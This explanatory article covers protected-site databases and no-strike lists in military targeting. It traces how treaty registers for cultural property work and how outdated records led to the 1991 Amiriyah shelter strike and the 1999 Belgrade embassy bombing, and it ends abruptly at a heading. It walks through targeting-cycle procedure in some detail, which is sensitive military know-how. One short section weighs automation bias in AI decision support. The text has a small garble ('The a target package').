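# Protected-Site Databases and AI-Assisted Military Targeting

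## What protected-site databases are and how they enter a targeting decision

A protected-site database is a set of records of places that armed forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, museums and the embassies of states that have no part in the war. Militaries keep their own records, and treaty bodies and aid organisations keep others, some of which they share. Militaries also keep records of foreign facilities that they may one day want to attack, sometimes in the same computer system. Officers who plan strikes use both kinds of records. A record can become outdated if a building changes after it was last checked. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, that US records still listed as part of a naval base.

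### The duties behind the lists

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires the parties to a war to distinguish at all times between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian objects.

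By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran had signed without ratifying, and Israel had never signed. But lawyers widely regard the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the Minab strike, makes this point and also stresses the definition's closing words, which require judging the object as it is at the time of attack. A database entry, however, records what an analyst saw on some earlier day.

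If an attacker is unsure whether a school, a house, a place of worship or another object normally devoted to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) of the treaty requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Just Security cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* for the presumption that schools are civilian. The Article 52(3) presumption applies only in cases of doubt, so it may not protect a civilian building that an official database lists under "barracks", because an officer who reads that entry may have no doubt about the building's use.

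Article 57 governs how much that officer ought to doubt. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and that no special protection covers it. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (November 2021) defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in all the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concedes in its glossary that the word's meaning remains controversial, and that the importance and urgency of destroying a target may affect it. Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current when the target is a fixed building that the attacker can observe. This is an interpretation,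 since the treaty sets no age limit on data, but rereading an old entry hardly seems to count as verification.

On one reading, the duty of distinction is objective, and an attack directed at a school violates it even if the planners honestly believed the target was lawful. The United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which a reasonable belief that the target was lawful is enough. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016), since replaced by a 2021 edition, also rules out judgment by hindsight, but it does not excuse recklessness, negligence or wilful blindness. Under both the US and NATO standards, much depends on what the users of a database knew, or should have known, about its condition.

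A protected object can also lose its protection. A school in which an army stores shells may become a military objective for as long as the army uses it that way. A civilian hospital, by contrast, loses protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and only after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, that is ignored. The presence of armed guards or wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act. Even after a site loses protection, an attacker must not attack it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Because buildings can gain or lose protection, an outdated record may list a site that is no longer protected or omit one that now is.

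### The lists and the database

A no-strike list names the protected objects that a military's forces may not attack while those objects are listed. Under US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the entries include cultural and religious sites, hospitals, schools and the embassies of noncombatant countries. The publication states that the no-strike list "is not a target list", because nothing on it is a target.

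The sites on the list are not exactly the sites that the law protects. Commanders and governments also list places for policy reasons, such as to avoid offending a friendly government. Germany therefore added a formal note to the 2016 NATO text because it wanted to make it "crystal clear" that an attack on a listed site is not always a violation of law. It is more dangerous when the list omits a site that the law protects. Additional Protocol I invites the warring parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are, but adds that failing to do so does not release anyone from the duty to respect those units. An unlisted hospital therefore has the same legal protection as a listed one.

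A restricted target list sounds similar but has a different function. It lists valid military targets that forces may attack only under stated limits or with higher approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile-phone towers that the enemy uses but on which friendly forces also rely. NATO adds that a target may be worth more as a source of intelligence than destroyed, or that the country may need it for reconstruction after the war. A restricted target is still lawful to attack, and whoever imposed the restriction can lift it. If a hospital were put on this list by mistake, attacking it would require extra approvals, but the list would not identify it as protected.

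Target lists draw on a target database, the authoritative store of records on foreign facilities. The US version is the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds both potential targets and no-strike entries. Under the arrangement NATO described in 2016, the alliance's operational command worked from an extract of the MIDB, and member states contributed records to an integrated database of all potential targets in the area of interest. Staff drew up a joint target list and produced every other target list from it, except the no-strike list. The target lists stayed linked, so a correction or an error in the database would carry through to all of them.

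### From first record to strike

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst studying satellite images in 2014 sees army lorries queuing outside a long brick shed beside a railway yard, and enters the shed in the target database as a vehicle-repair depot. NATO has five basic standards for such an entry: identification, location, function, significance and description. In 2018 a colleague checks the entry and correctly confirms it. In 2019 the army moves out and the town opens a clinic there. Nobody changes the entry, so it becomes a stale record, meaning one that was once correct but no longer matches what is on the ground.

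This could also happen without anyone breaking a rule. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) relays a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's testimony that internal requirements called for developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years. On that schedule, the shed's next check would fall between 2021 and 2023, so its entry would still meet the requirement if a war began in 2020.

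In that war, the commander begins by setting objectives, including stopping the enemy from repairing vehicles. Targeting staff break the enemy's forces down into systems and components, then search the database for facilities that perform each function. This first use of the database turns up the shed because its recorded function fits. Staff nominate the shed and open an electronic target folder. This uses the database a second time, because in the US system the folder takes its catalogue number from the entity's identifier in a national database. Imagery, analysis and legal notes will all go into this folder, under the 2014 record. When the folder meets the required standard, the shed moves to a list of candidate targets.

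Target vetting may come next, when intelligence analysts check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. In NATO's 2016 text, intelligence staff vet each selected target to make sure that it performs the function attributed to it; the 2021 edition has an intelligence-led "quality control" instead. Vetting is optional in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine. The commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may also have a civilian use. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because this would strain the intelligence agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, but the commander has to suspect a problem before ordering the check that would find it, and an old, tidy, once-confirmed entry for a repair depot gives little cause for suspicion. The commander is also not bound by the outcome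 of vetting. When vetting does take place, analysts read the database a third time, and its value depends on whether they also look at something else, such as a recent image. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought to public notice a US targeting manual that warns in bold type that failures of due diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions".

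The next step is target validation, in which a board of operations staff, intelligence staff and a legal adviser normally checks that attacking the proposed target would be lawful and within the commander's orders. The board works from the target folder, which relies on the database. NATO also expects validation to cover the accuracy and credibility of the sources. The legal adviser can confirm that a repair depot is a military objective, which it plainly is. Whether the shed is a repair depot is a question of fact, and Just Security argues that a legal review that starts from an outdated classification will not reveal the error. The shed then goes on the joint target list or, if it needs special handling, the restricted target list.

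Staff then match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm the attack would cause to civilians and civilian objects. They check the no-strike list for protected places nearby. They might find a church across the tracks and choose a smaller bomb to spare it. But the records wrongly list the shed as an army workshop. That error made the shed a target, and it also keeps the patients inside out of the estimate, which makes the attack look proportionate.

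Targeting staff condense each folder into a short brief for the commander, who approves a prioritised list. The commander is therefore reading a summary of a folder that was itself built on an entry. US doctrine does advise giving the intelligence agencies a second chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if much time has passed since validation.

The last reading comes with the strike itself. Planners take the aimpoint's coordinates from the folder, and someone should positively identify the target, which for NATO means being reasonably certain of its function and location. An observer with a good view of the shed would see ambulances and call off the attack, as Article 57 demands. But it is not certain that anyone will look at that moment. The 2016 text places final identification in this phase, though Italy recorded its view that only dynamic targeting, the fast procedure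 for targets that planners did not schedule, always requires it then. On this view, the identification for a scheduled attack on a fixed building may date from earlier.

Dynamic targeting shortens the whole process, usually to fit within the current 24-hour period, and leaves less time for each check. Some attacks bypass the process altogether, because NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat and do not limit self-defence. Soldiers under fire may therefore call for a strike on a building that no board has considered. If that building is a hospital, the no-strike list may be the only record that could prevent the strike, provided that the people involved have it available.

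### Five kinds of failure

Records can fail at any of these points, and the failures differ enough to need separate remedies.

1. A protected site is missing from the no-strike list. The clinic may be new, or nobody may have surveyed the district. Staff who estimate collateral damage will not know that it is there.
2. A site is wrongly recorded as military. The shed became such a case through age, but an analyst can also misread a building from the start.
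3. The entry is correct but has the wrong location or outline. A hospital's coordinates may mark a gate 200 metres from the wards, or its outline may leave out a new wing. The outline of a genuine military base may likewise take in the school next door.
4. A correct entry never reaches the people who fire. Headquarters has the hospital on its list while the aircrew or the gunners do not. The US instruction on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), treats dissemination of the list as a topic of its own, apart from approval.
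5. The entry is deliberately false. A warring party might register an arms store as a clinic in order to shield it, or an intruder might alter a record so that a clinic appears as a depot.

Better no-strike lists can protect a site that was missing from them, but they do little for a site wrongly recorded as military. That error has to be fixed in the target database, by correcting or deleting the entry. Suppose that an aid organisation reports the clinic in the railway shed and an officer adds it to the no-strike list. The target database still lists the building as a depot, under a different name and identifier, and target lists are drawn from it. The new listing will save the clinic only if a person or a program compares the two sets of records by location, since comparing names or numbers would find no match. Even then, if the coordinates differ by forty metres, the clinic could appear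 on the planner's screen as a neighbour of the depot. The planner might then choose a weapon that would destroy the depot and spare the clinic, though they are the same building.

### Where AI decision support comes in

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a human to approve. In the story of the shed, it could run the first search of the database, assemble the folder, suggest a weapon and place the result in a queue. It could also compare the entry with last week's satellite image, if it is built to do so and someone supplies the image. Woodcock and Dorsey expect the speed and volume of such proposals to leave people less time to question each one. They also expect problems from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and add that a smooth interface can hide the data's provenance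 (who entered it, from what source and when). They base their argument on how such systems work, not on a measured comparison of errors with and without the software. An operator who sees the shed as one of several hundred ranked proposals, with no sign that it was last checked in 2018, has little reason to give it a second look.

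## Registering protected property under treaties, from 1954 to today

A state applies to have a site it holds entered in a treaty register, and an international body then informs other states. A no-strike list, by contrast, belongs to the force that might carry out the strike. Two treaty registers exist, both for cultural property and both run through UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The 1954 register has very few entries. The 1999 register stayed short for two decades, then grew quickly during the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon.

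### Special protection under the 1954 convention

The Hague Convention of 1954 protects cultural property at two levels. The ordinary level applies automatically to monuments, archaeological sites, museums, large libraries and archives of great importance to a people's heritage. States must not attack such property, or use it in ways likely to expose it to damage, unless military necessity "imperatively requires" doing so.

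The higher level, special protection, requires entry in the International Register of Cultural Property under Special Protection. The treaty text, printed in the United Nations' *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1956), sets two main conditions. The site must lie at "an adequate distance" from any large industrial centre and from important military objectives such as airfields, ports, broadcasting stations and main lines of communication. It must also have no military use. Moving troops through a historic town centre counts as military use, so this condition is hard for such centres to meet. The distance rule has two exceptions. A shelter for movable treasures may be anywhere if bombs would probably not damage it. A site near a port or a railway station qualifies if the state promises not to use that facility in wartime and to divert all traffic from it.

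The state applies to UNESCO's Director-General, describing where the site is and certifying that it meets the conditions. The Director-General sends copies to all the convention's member states, which have four months to object. They may object only on the grounds that the site is not cultural property or that it fails the conditions. If nobody objects, the Director-General enters the site in the register and sends out certified copies. The entry takes effect thirty days later, so even an uncontested application may take about five months. If a state objects and has not withdrawn its objection after six months, the applicant may ask for arbitration. Either side can refuse to arbitrate, in which case the objection succeeds only if two-thirds of the member states voting confirm it.

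Few states have registered any sites. Fobbe (2025), in *How to protect outstanding cultural heritage from the ravages of war*, counts eighteen sites ever registered. Three left the register in 1994 and one in 2000. Nine of the remaining fourteen are Mexican sites added in 2015. Until then, the Vatican was the only heritage site on the register, and the other entries were storage refuges. The Vatican entry covers all of Vatican City, according to the Compendium of Cultural Policies and Trends' *Cultural and creative sectors* (2017).

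Fobbe puts much of the blame on the distance rule. Important monuments tend to stand in cities, and it remains unclear what distance is adequate. Italy hoped to register Venice, Siena and the centre of Florence, among other places, but could not. The Soviet Union did not try, explaining that its traditional cultural centres were also centres of political and industrial power.

The objection procedure caused further problems in 1972, when war reached the Cambodian province that contains Angkor. Cambodia, then called the Khmer Republic, applied to register the monuments there and a refuge for movable objects. Cuba, Egypt, Romania and Yugoslavia objected because they did not regard its government as legitimate. This was not one of the two permitted grounds, but any objection holds up an entry until the objector withdraws or loses. The Khmer Republic decided against a long and costly arbitration,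 so the objections blocked the registration. The Director-General could not enter the sites provisionally either, because the rules allow that only when war breaks out after a state has applied. No state registered anything more for 43 years.

Governments turned instead to the World Heritage List, which UNESCO keeps under a separate treaty of 1972. Listing brings publicity, but Fobbe points out that it adds no legal protection in war beyond the ordinary level of the 1954 convention. It is also slow, and a 2007 review found that British nominations took 4.8 years on average. A faster route exists for emergencies. Geranpayeh (2026) reported in *Sites in Iran, Lebanon and Palestine among 25 new additions* that three sites joined the list by that route in July 2026 and went straight onto the list of World Heritage in danger.

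### Enhanced protection under the 1999 protocol

In 1999 states adopted a Second Protocol to the Hague Convention, with a new register called the International List of Cultural Property under Enhanced Protection. The protocol has no distance rule. Its Article 10, as printed in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024), sets three conditions:

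1. The property is cultural heritage "of the greatest importance for humanity".
2. Domestic law and administration recognise its exceptional value and give it the highest level of protection.
3. Nobody uses it for military purposes or to shield military sites, and the state that controls it has declared that nobody will.

Only a state that has joined the protocol and has jurisdiction or control over the property can apply. Other member states and expert organisations, including the Blue Shield, a non-governmental body that works to protect cultural property in war, can recommend a site to the committee that runs the list. But the committee can then only invite the state concerned to apply.

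That committee has twelve member states, elected by all the states in the protocol. When a state requests a listing, the committee informs the other states in the protocol, which have sixty days to comment. Their comments must be factual and concern the three conditions. The applicant can reply before the committee votes. By Fobbe's account, a request normally needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes if all twelve members vote. If another state has submitted comments against it, the threshold rises to four-fifths, or ten votes. A single hostile government can therefore make listing harder, but it cannot block a site as four governments blocked Angkor. Protection starts as soon as a site is listed.

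The committee can waive the second condition, on domestic law, if the applicant also asks for international help. It did so in 2016 for the Tomb of Askia in Mali, giving the government eighteen months and a grant to pass the necessary laws. In 2018 it extended the deadline by two years because of the security situation.

A state at war can also use an emergency procedure. The committee considers comments on a faster schedule and can grant provisional protection by a four-fifths vote while the regular procedure continues. To receive provisional protection, the site need only meet the first and third conditions. Unlike the 1954 rules, this procedure is open to a state that did not apply before the fighting began.

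A listed site can lose its protection in two ways. The committee can suspend or cancel the status if the site no longer meets one of the conditions, or if someone seriously violates its immunity by using it in support of military action. It must hear member states' views before it decides. The site also loses protection, without a vote, for as long as its use makes it a military objective. Even then, an enemy may attack only if no other feasible means would end that use. The highest operational level of command must order the attack, and the attacker must first give a warning and a reasonable time to comply, unless immediate self-defence makes this impossible. For a site under the older special protection, a division commander could set immunity aside on grounds of "unavoidable military necessity".

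These rules bind only states that have joined the protocol or that accept and apply it. In early 2019, Fobbe counted 82 members, compared with 133 for the 1954 convention, and called the United States "a key absence". Russia and Israel have not joined either. The protocol also exempts soldiers of non-member states from individual criminal responsibility under it, though other law may still apply to them. In 2024, UNESCO warned that attacks on newly listed Lebanese sites could be grounds for prosecution, but this exemption limited prosecution under the protocol.

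### Wartime listings since 2022

In early 2019 the enhanced list included seventeen sites in ten countries. Fobbe noted that all of them except Lithuania had served on the committee at some point, and took this as a sign that only experts knew of the system.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed this. Ukraine had 25 sites on the list in late 2024, when the committee added two more, the Babyn Yar memorial reserve and the Odesa Literary Museum, according to the Ministry of Culture and Strategic Communications of Ukraine's *UNESCO adds two more Ukrainian cultural heritage sites*. The committee added another 19 in December 2025, bringing the total to 46, UNITED24 Media's *UNESCO Grants Highest Protection to 19 More Ukrainian Heritage Sites* reported. Ukraine's culture minister told Interfax-Ukraine that no state had previously used the mechanism on a large scale during a war.

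Lebanon used the emergency procedure twice. In November 2024 the committee gave provisional protection to 34 sites, including the ancient cities of Baalbek and Tyre, both close to recent strikes, according to the U.S. Committee of the Blue Shield's *UNESCO protects Lebanese sites*. On 1 April 2026, a month into the war that began with the attack on Iran, the committee added 39 at an extraordinary session. It also approved more than $100,000 for emergency work, Mullally (2026) reported in *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 cultural sites in Lebanon*.

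UN reports differ on Lebanon's total. *UNESCO grants 'enhanced protection' to cultural heritage sites in the Middle East* (Sarkis, 2026) gave it as 39 and called this the most of any country. But Krista Pikkat, the UNESCO official interviewed for that article, spoke of 39 "additional" sites in the footage that accompanies the UNOG Newsroom's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East*. ICOMOS Lebanon (2026), the national branch of a conservation professionals' association, also counted the 39 on top of the earlier 34. The total is surely 73, because 39 would not have been the most of any country when Ukraine already had 46. Together with Ukraine's 46 and the seventeen sites of 2019, that puts at least 136 entries on the whole list by April 2026, if the committee has removed none. Any other listings since 2019 would raise the number.

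Iran was slower to act, and strikes had already damaged the Golestan Palace in Tehran by the time a deputy minister asked UNESCO, on 7 March 2026, to put all of Iran's World Heritage sites under enhanced protection. The request included precise coordinates, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran seeks urgent UNESCO shield for heritage sites*. In a later Iran Daily article, *Iran calls for legal case on Golestan Palace, pushes UNESCO action*, a speaker still called the listing "pursuable" but warned that Iran could lose the chance if its paperwork was late.

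Listed sites can still be damaged. Tyre had been on the list for well over a year when UNESCO confirmed damage there in April 2026. It is hard to tell from such cases whether listing reduces attacks, because states at war tend to apply first for the sites in most danger. Damage rates among listed sites are weak evidence either way unless researchers compare them with rates at similar unlisted sites nearby.

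### Emblems and hospital zones

A pilot or a gunner may never see the register, so the 1954 convention also provides a sign for the building, a blue and white shield pointed at the bottom. A single shield may mark any protected cultural property, while three shields in a triangle mark property under special protection. In 2015 the protocol's member states adopted another version for enhanced protection, a blue shield with a red outline. Putting a shield on a building requires a dated and signed authorisation from the state.

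The convention largely lets each state decide how visible to make the shield. For sites under special protection, the regulations in the United Nations text require signs at the entrance or around the perimeter that are visible from the ground. Only vehicles carrying cultural property must also display the sign so that aircraft can see it. The German broadcaster DW reported that during the 2026 war, Iranian authorities placed blue and white shields on roofs across the country. A roof sign can prevent an attack only if somebody looks at the building, or a recent image of it, before the strike.

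The Geneva Conventions of 1949 let civilian hospitals display the red cross or red crescent if the state authorises it, and require the state to give them certificates of their status. Additional Protocol I adds a sign of three orange circles for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.

The closest thing to a register for medical sites is the system of hospital and safety zones. The First Geneva Convention provides for hospital zones for wounded and sick soldiers. The Fourth provides for zones for certain civilians, including the wounded, the sick, the elderly, children under fifteen and expectant mothers. Each convention has a model agreement attached, under which governments send one another lists of their zones, in peacetime or when fighting starts. An enemy that thinks a zone breaks the conditions can refuse to recognise it or insist on inspection. The zones must be thinly populated and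 far from military objectives, which rules out most city hospitals for much the same reason that special protection ruled out Florence. States have seldom created such zones.

### Schools and hospitals without a register

No treaty body keeps a world register of schools or ordinary hospitals. Both have legal protection without one, and aid agencies give warring parties the coordinates of some of them, but no committee checks these coordinates or notifies other states of them. The number of schools and hospitals alone would make it difficult to list them as UNESCO lists cultural property. The UNOG Newsroom reported that the UN children's agency had counted almost 2,000 attacks on education in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. During the same war, the UNESCO committee added 46 Ukrainian sites to the enhanced list, after examining a request for each.

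The main international text on schools is the Safe Schools Declaration, which states began to endorse at a conference in Oslo in 2015. It is a political commitment and is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to use guidelines that ask armed forces not to use working schools to support their military effort. The guidelines also ask attackers to consider alternatives before striking a school that has become a military objective, and to warn the enemy first where feasible. Endorsing states promise to collect data on attacks, investigate violations and help victims. About 120 states had endorsed the declaration by 2025, but the United States and Iran had not.

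The declaration calls for data on past attacks, but not for publishing or exchanging the locations of schools. A government could carry out all its commitments and still give a foreign air force no way to learn that a building inside an old military compound had become a school. The guidelines do reduce one source of confusion, since an analyst is less likely to mistake a school for a barracks if soldiers never move into schools.

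### The lists that scholars made for Iraq and Libya

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, treaty registers contained little that a military planner could use. Iraq had no site under special protection, the enhanced-protection list did not yet exist, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had joined the 1954 convention. Iraq had asked UNESCO to add hundreds of sites to the World Heritage List quickly. Fobbe writes that UNESCO refused and said the process would take at least eighteen months.

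Archaeologists therefore went directly to the armed forces. McGuire Gibson of the University of Chicago, who had excavated in Iraq for decades, met Pentagon officials in January 2003 and gave them the locations of, by most accounts, 4,000 or more sites. He stressed that the National Museum in Baghdad was the most important. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence consulted the archaeologist Peter Stone, who provided a much shorter list of 36 important sites. A long list is useful when a computer checks every proposed aimpoint, and a short one helps a commander with few troops decide what to guard.

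The bombing largely spared the archaeological sites. The museum also escaped the bombs, but looters broke in during the second week of April and took some 15,000 objects while American troops were in the city. Coalition forces later built a base on the ruins of Babylon, digging trenches and levelling ground for vehicles and helicopters. A no-strike entry does nothing to prevent either kind of damage, because it identifies a site that aircrew must not bomb but gives ground troops no orders. Fobbe proposes separate "no-loot lists" of the objects and collections that commanders should send soldiers to guard.

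When the air campaign over Libya began in March 2011, the US Committee of the Blue Shield organised a similar effort under its president, Corine Wegener, a former army officer. Archaeologists who had worked in the country, among them Susan Kane of Oberlin College, helped gather the names and geographic coordinates of sites within days. The list, much shorter than Gibson's, went to the Defense Intelligence Agency and reached NATO's planners. Coordinates were the right format for a no-strike list, but a single point poorly describes an ancient city that covers many hectares.

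Blue Shield representatives who visited Libya that September found little damage from the air campaign at the sites they saw. That alone proves little, since most ruins stand far from anything worth bombing. The hilltop Roman fort at Ras al-Margeb, near Leptis Magna, is better evidence because government forces had parked radar vehicles beside it. NATO destroyed the vehicles with precision weapons, and the fort suffered only minor shrapnel damage. Knowing where the fort was could have affected the choice of weapon.

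These efforts depended on a few scholars with the right contacts, who had to start when war was already close. Some armed forces have since made the work more permanent. An article by Stone led directly to the creation of a Cultural Property Protection Unit in the British armed forces, according to the author's note to Stone (2022).

### The case for and against public registration

The best reason to register a site is that it gives attackers notice. An officer whose headquarters has received a museum's coordinates through official channels can hardly claim to have reasonably believed the building was a barracks. Listing also binds the state that holds the site, which must declare that nobody will use it for military purposes. A military's own no-strike list does not impose this duty on its opponent.

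Notice of a listing may not reach every party to a conflict. The protocol directs UNESCO to notify its member states and the UN Secretary-General of each listing, so Lebanon's entries do not automatically reach Israel. In an emergency the committee must send the request to "all Parties to the conflict", but the protocol defines "Party" as a state that has joined it, which on a literal reading leaves out an enemy that has not. Even so, in 2026 UNESCO sent the coordinates of World Heritage sites and sites of national significance to all the parties concerned, according to ArtDependence's *UNESCO expresses Concern over the Protection of Cultural Heritage Sites*. Each recipient still has to enter them in its no-strike list and compare them with its target database. Fobbe recommends that armed forces check the enhanced list regularly and treat it as the minimum content of their no-strike lists,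 which would help, but the protocol does not expressly require it.

Some governments have hesitated because a public list might serve as a "hit list" for groups that want to destroy heritage. Fobbe answers that the Islamic State group destroyed much of Iraq's heritage without needing an international list, because the sites were well known locally. Fobbe adds that nobody would think of keeping World Heritage sites secret. I find no good reply to this for famous monuments.

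The case for publishing locations is weaker for the refuges that the 1954 register was partly meant for. A depot full of paintings may be safer if thieves do not know where it is. Publishing the locations of hospitals and shelters could also help an enemy that wants to harm civilians. A dishonest state could also register a site falsely.

Registration also depends on the state that holds the site. A government may neglect the heritage of a minority it dislikes, lack the staff to prepare the file, or want to keep soldiers at the site. *International Humanitarian Law and the Protection of Cultural Property*, a chapter in a Getty volume, argues that the existing law is comprehensive and that governments should now focus on implementing it. On registration, however, the law itself seems to be part of the problem, because outsiders can recommend a site but only the state that holds it can list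 it.

The last objection is that a list of protected places may make unlisted places look unprotected. The ordinary protection of the 1954 convention applies whether or not a site is listed. But Fobbe records that some people have argued that it covers only registered sites, a reading that the treaty's text does not support. An officer in a hurry could make the same mistake. In early 2019, a search of the enhanced list for Iraq, Syria, Yemen or Libya would have returned nothing.

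## Strikes caused by wrong or missing records, 1991 to 2001

UNESCO's registers do not cover bomb shelters, embassies or relief warehouses, because these are not cultural property. Their safety in an air war depends largely on how the attacker's own records identify them. US aircraft bombed a shelter in Baghdad in 1991, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and Red Cross warehouses in Kabul in 2001. In all three cases the bombs hit the buildings that planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what the buildings were or who was in them.

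### The Amiriyah shelter, 1991

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, in the fourth week of the air war against Iraq, two F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on a concrete shelter in Amiriyah, a residential district of Baghdad. US planners called it the Al-Firdos bunker. Hundreds of civilians, many of them women and children, were spending the night inside, and the most commonly cited death toll is 408. A chronology kept by the Institute for Palestine Studies records that Iraq described the building that day as a residential bomb shelter, while the United States described it as a command-and-control bunker.

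Iraq had used the shelter for civil defence during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and US officials later conceded that they had known this. But by February 1991, US analysts believed the shelter had become a military command post. They had seen camouflage on the roof and a fence around the site and had picked up military communications, and an informant had reported that Iraqi intelligence staff worked there.

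The analysts may have been partly right. Residents quoted in Al Jazeera's *Amiriyah bombing 30 years on* said members of Iraqi intelligence had often visited the building. But families with children had also been going in and out for weeks. According to Middle East Watch's 1991 investigation, *Needless deaths in the Gulf War*, the building was plainly marked as a public shelter.

The record was therefore wrong mainly in what it left out. The building probably had two functions, but analysts had replaced one with the other. A fuller entry might not have ruled out an attack, but it would have added hundreds of people to the estimate of civilian harm. The neighbours could have supplied the missing fact, but US analysts had no way to ask them and had to rely on surveillance. Having no reports of civilians, they concluded that there were none. An evening image might have shown families arriving.

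The United States accused Iraq of deliberately putting civilians in the shelter, either to hide its real use or to exploit their deaths, according to a later RFE/RL report. If so, Iraq shares the blame. But an attacker who suspects an enemy of using human shields has more reason to check for civilians.

After the strike, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, reviewed proposed targets in Baghdad himself, and attacks on the city centre fell sharply. His review added a more senior approval but did not improve the records he would read.

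### The address on Bulevar Umetnosti

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo, a US B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured at least 20 embassy staff.

Two official accounts explain the strike in detail. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) is the text of what a US under secretary of state told the Chinese government that June. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) is the CIA director's testimony to the House intelligence committee in July, with the questions that followed.

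The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought supplies for the Yugoslav military. CIA officers began to consider it in March. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted local commercial maps from 1989 and 1996 and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the embassy's correct location. The 1989 map was made before the embassy moved to New Belgrade, the 1996 map left the embassy out, and the 1997 map put it at its former address and showed an unnamed building on its real site.

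An intelligence officer then estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that soldiers use in the field. As Pickering described it, the officer

1. marked three landmarks with known addresses on the 1997 map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti;
2. drew parallel lines from those addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti;
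3. gave the points where the lines met the boulevard the same street numbers as the landmarks, and worked out from them where number 2 should be.

This works only if parallel streets are numbered the same way, in the same sequence and with odd and even numbers on the same sides. If one street begins further south than its neighbour, number 2 on the first may stand level with number 14 on the second, and a line drawn straight across from number 2 will end six buildings from the right door. In Belgrade several of the assumptions were false, and the officer's estimate fell on the Chinese embassy, in a small side street about 300 metres from the directorate.

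Tenet said the technique gives only an approximate location and that nobody should use it to aim bombs. But the CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody at any of them explained the method or asked about it. The a target package the agency sent out contained no warning that the location was an estimate. Reviewers at the Pentagon and at US European Command, which oversaw the American part of the campaign, assumed the location was accurate. They asked whether the directorate was a lawful and useful target, and how to limit the damage to its surroundings. Tenet told the committee that "everybody assumed that there would be another check someplace else."

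The CIA had never assembled a complete target package by itself, and the office responsible had little preparation for it. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a media-watch group's summary of the newspaper's findings in April 2000, identifies the office as the Counter-Proliferation Division, a small unit that followed the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The newspaper's sources said the division acted on its own initiative, while Tenet said the military command had told the agency in March that it was looking for more targets. Both accounts could be true if the command asked for ideas in general and the division volunteered this one.

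### Why the databases could not catch the error

European Command's staff checked the package by comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those that the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon's map-making body, had entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process". It could have caught a typing mistake, but the two sets of coordinates agreed because they described the same wrong building.

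Another check looked for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the target. If any database had given the embassy's real location, this check would have shown staff that the embassy and the supposed directorate were one building. But every database that listed the embassy still had it in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, where it had been until 1996. Their agreement was not strong evidence that the address was correct. Pickering told the Chinese government that the agencies had not built the target databases and the "no-hit" databases independently, so the same outdated entry appeared in both.

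Analysts also checked satellite images, which were independent of the databases, and saw no flags, seals or other signs of an embassy. They assumed the target had been correctly identified and were looking for protected places around it. They do not seem to have asked whether the building looked like the directorate. According to FAIR's summary, a senior intelligence official told the *New York Times* that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.

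Many people could have corrected the embassy's entry. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the right address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. According to Tenet, the databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and the agencies paid little attention to foreign embassies. Managers often cut database work first when money or staff ran short, and the people who maintained the databases got little credit.

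Some members of Congress suspected that Yugoslavia itself had been a low priority, as one agency had told the committee. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed, saying that the Balkans had been in the top tier for years. But he conceded that database work on the region, which had missed the embassy's move across the river, might not have received the same priority.

### The officer who doubted the location

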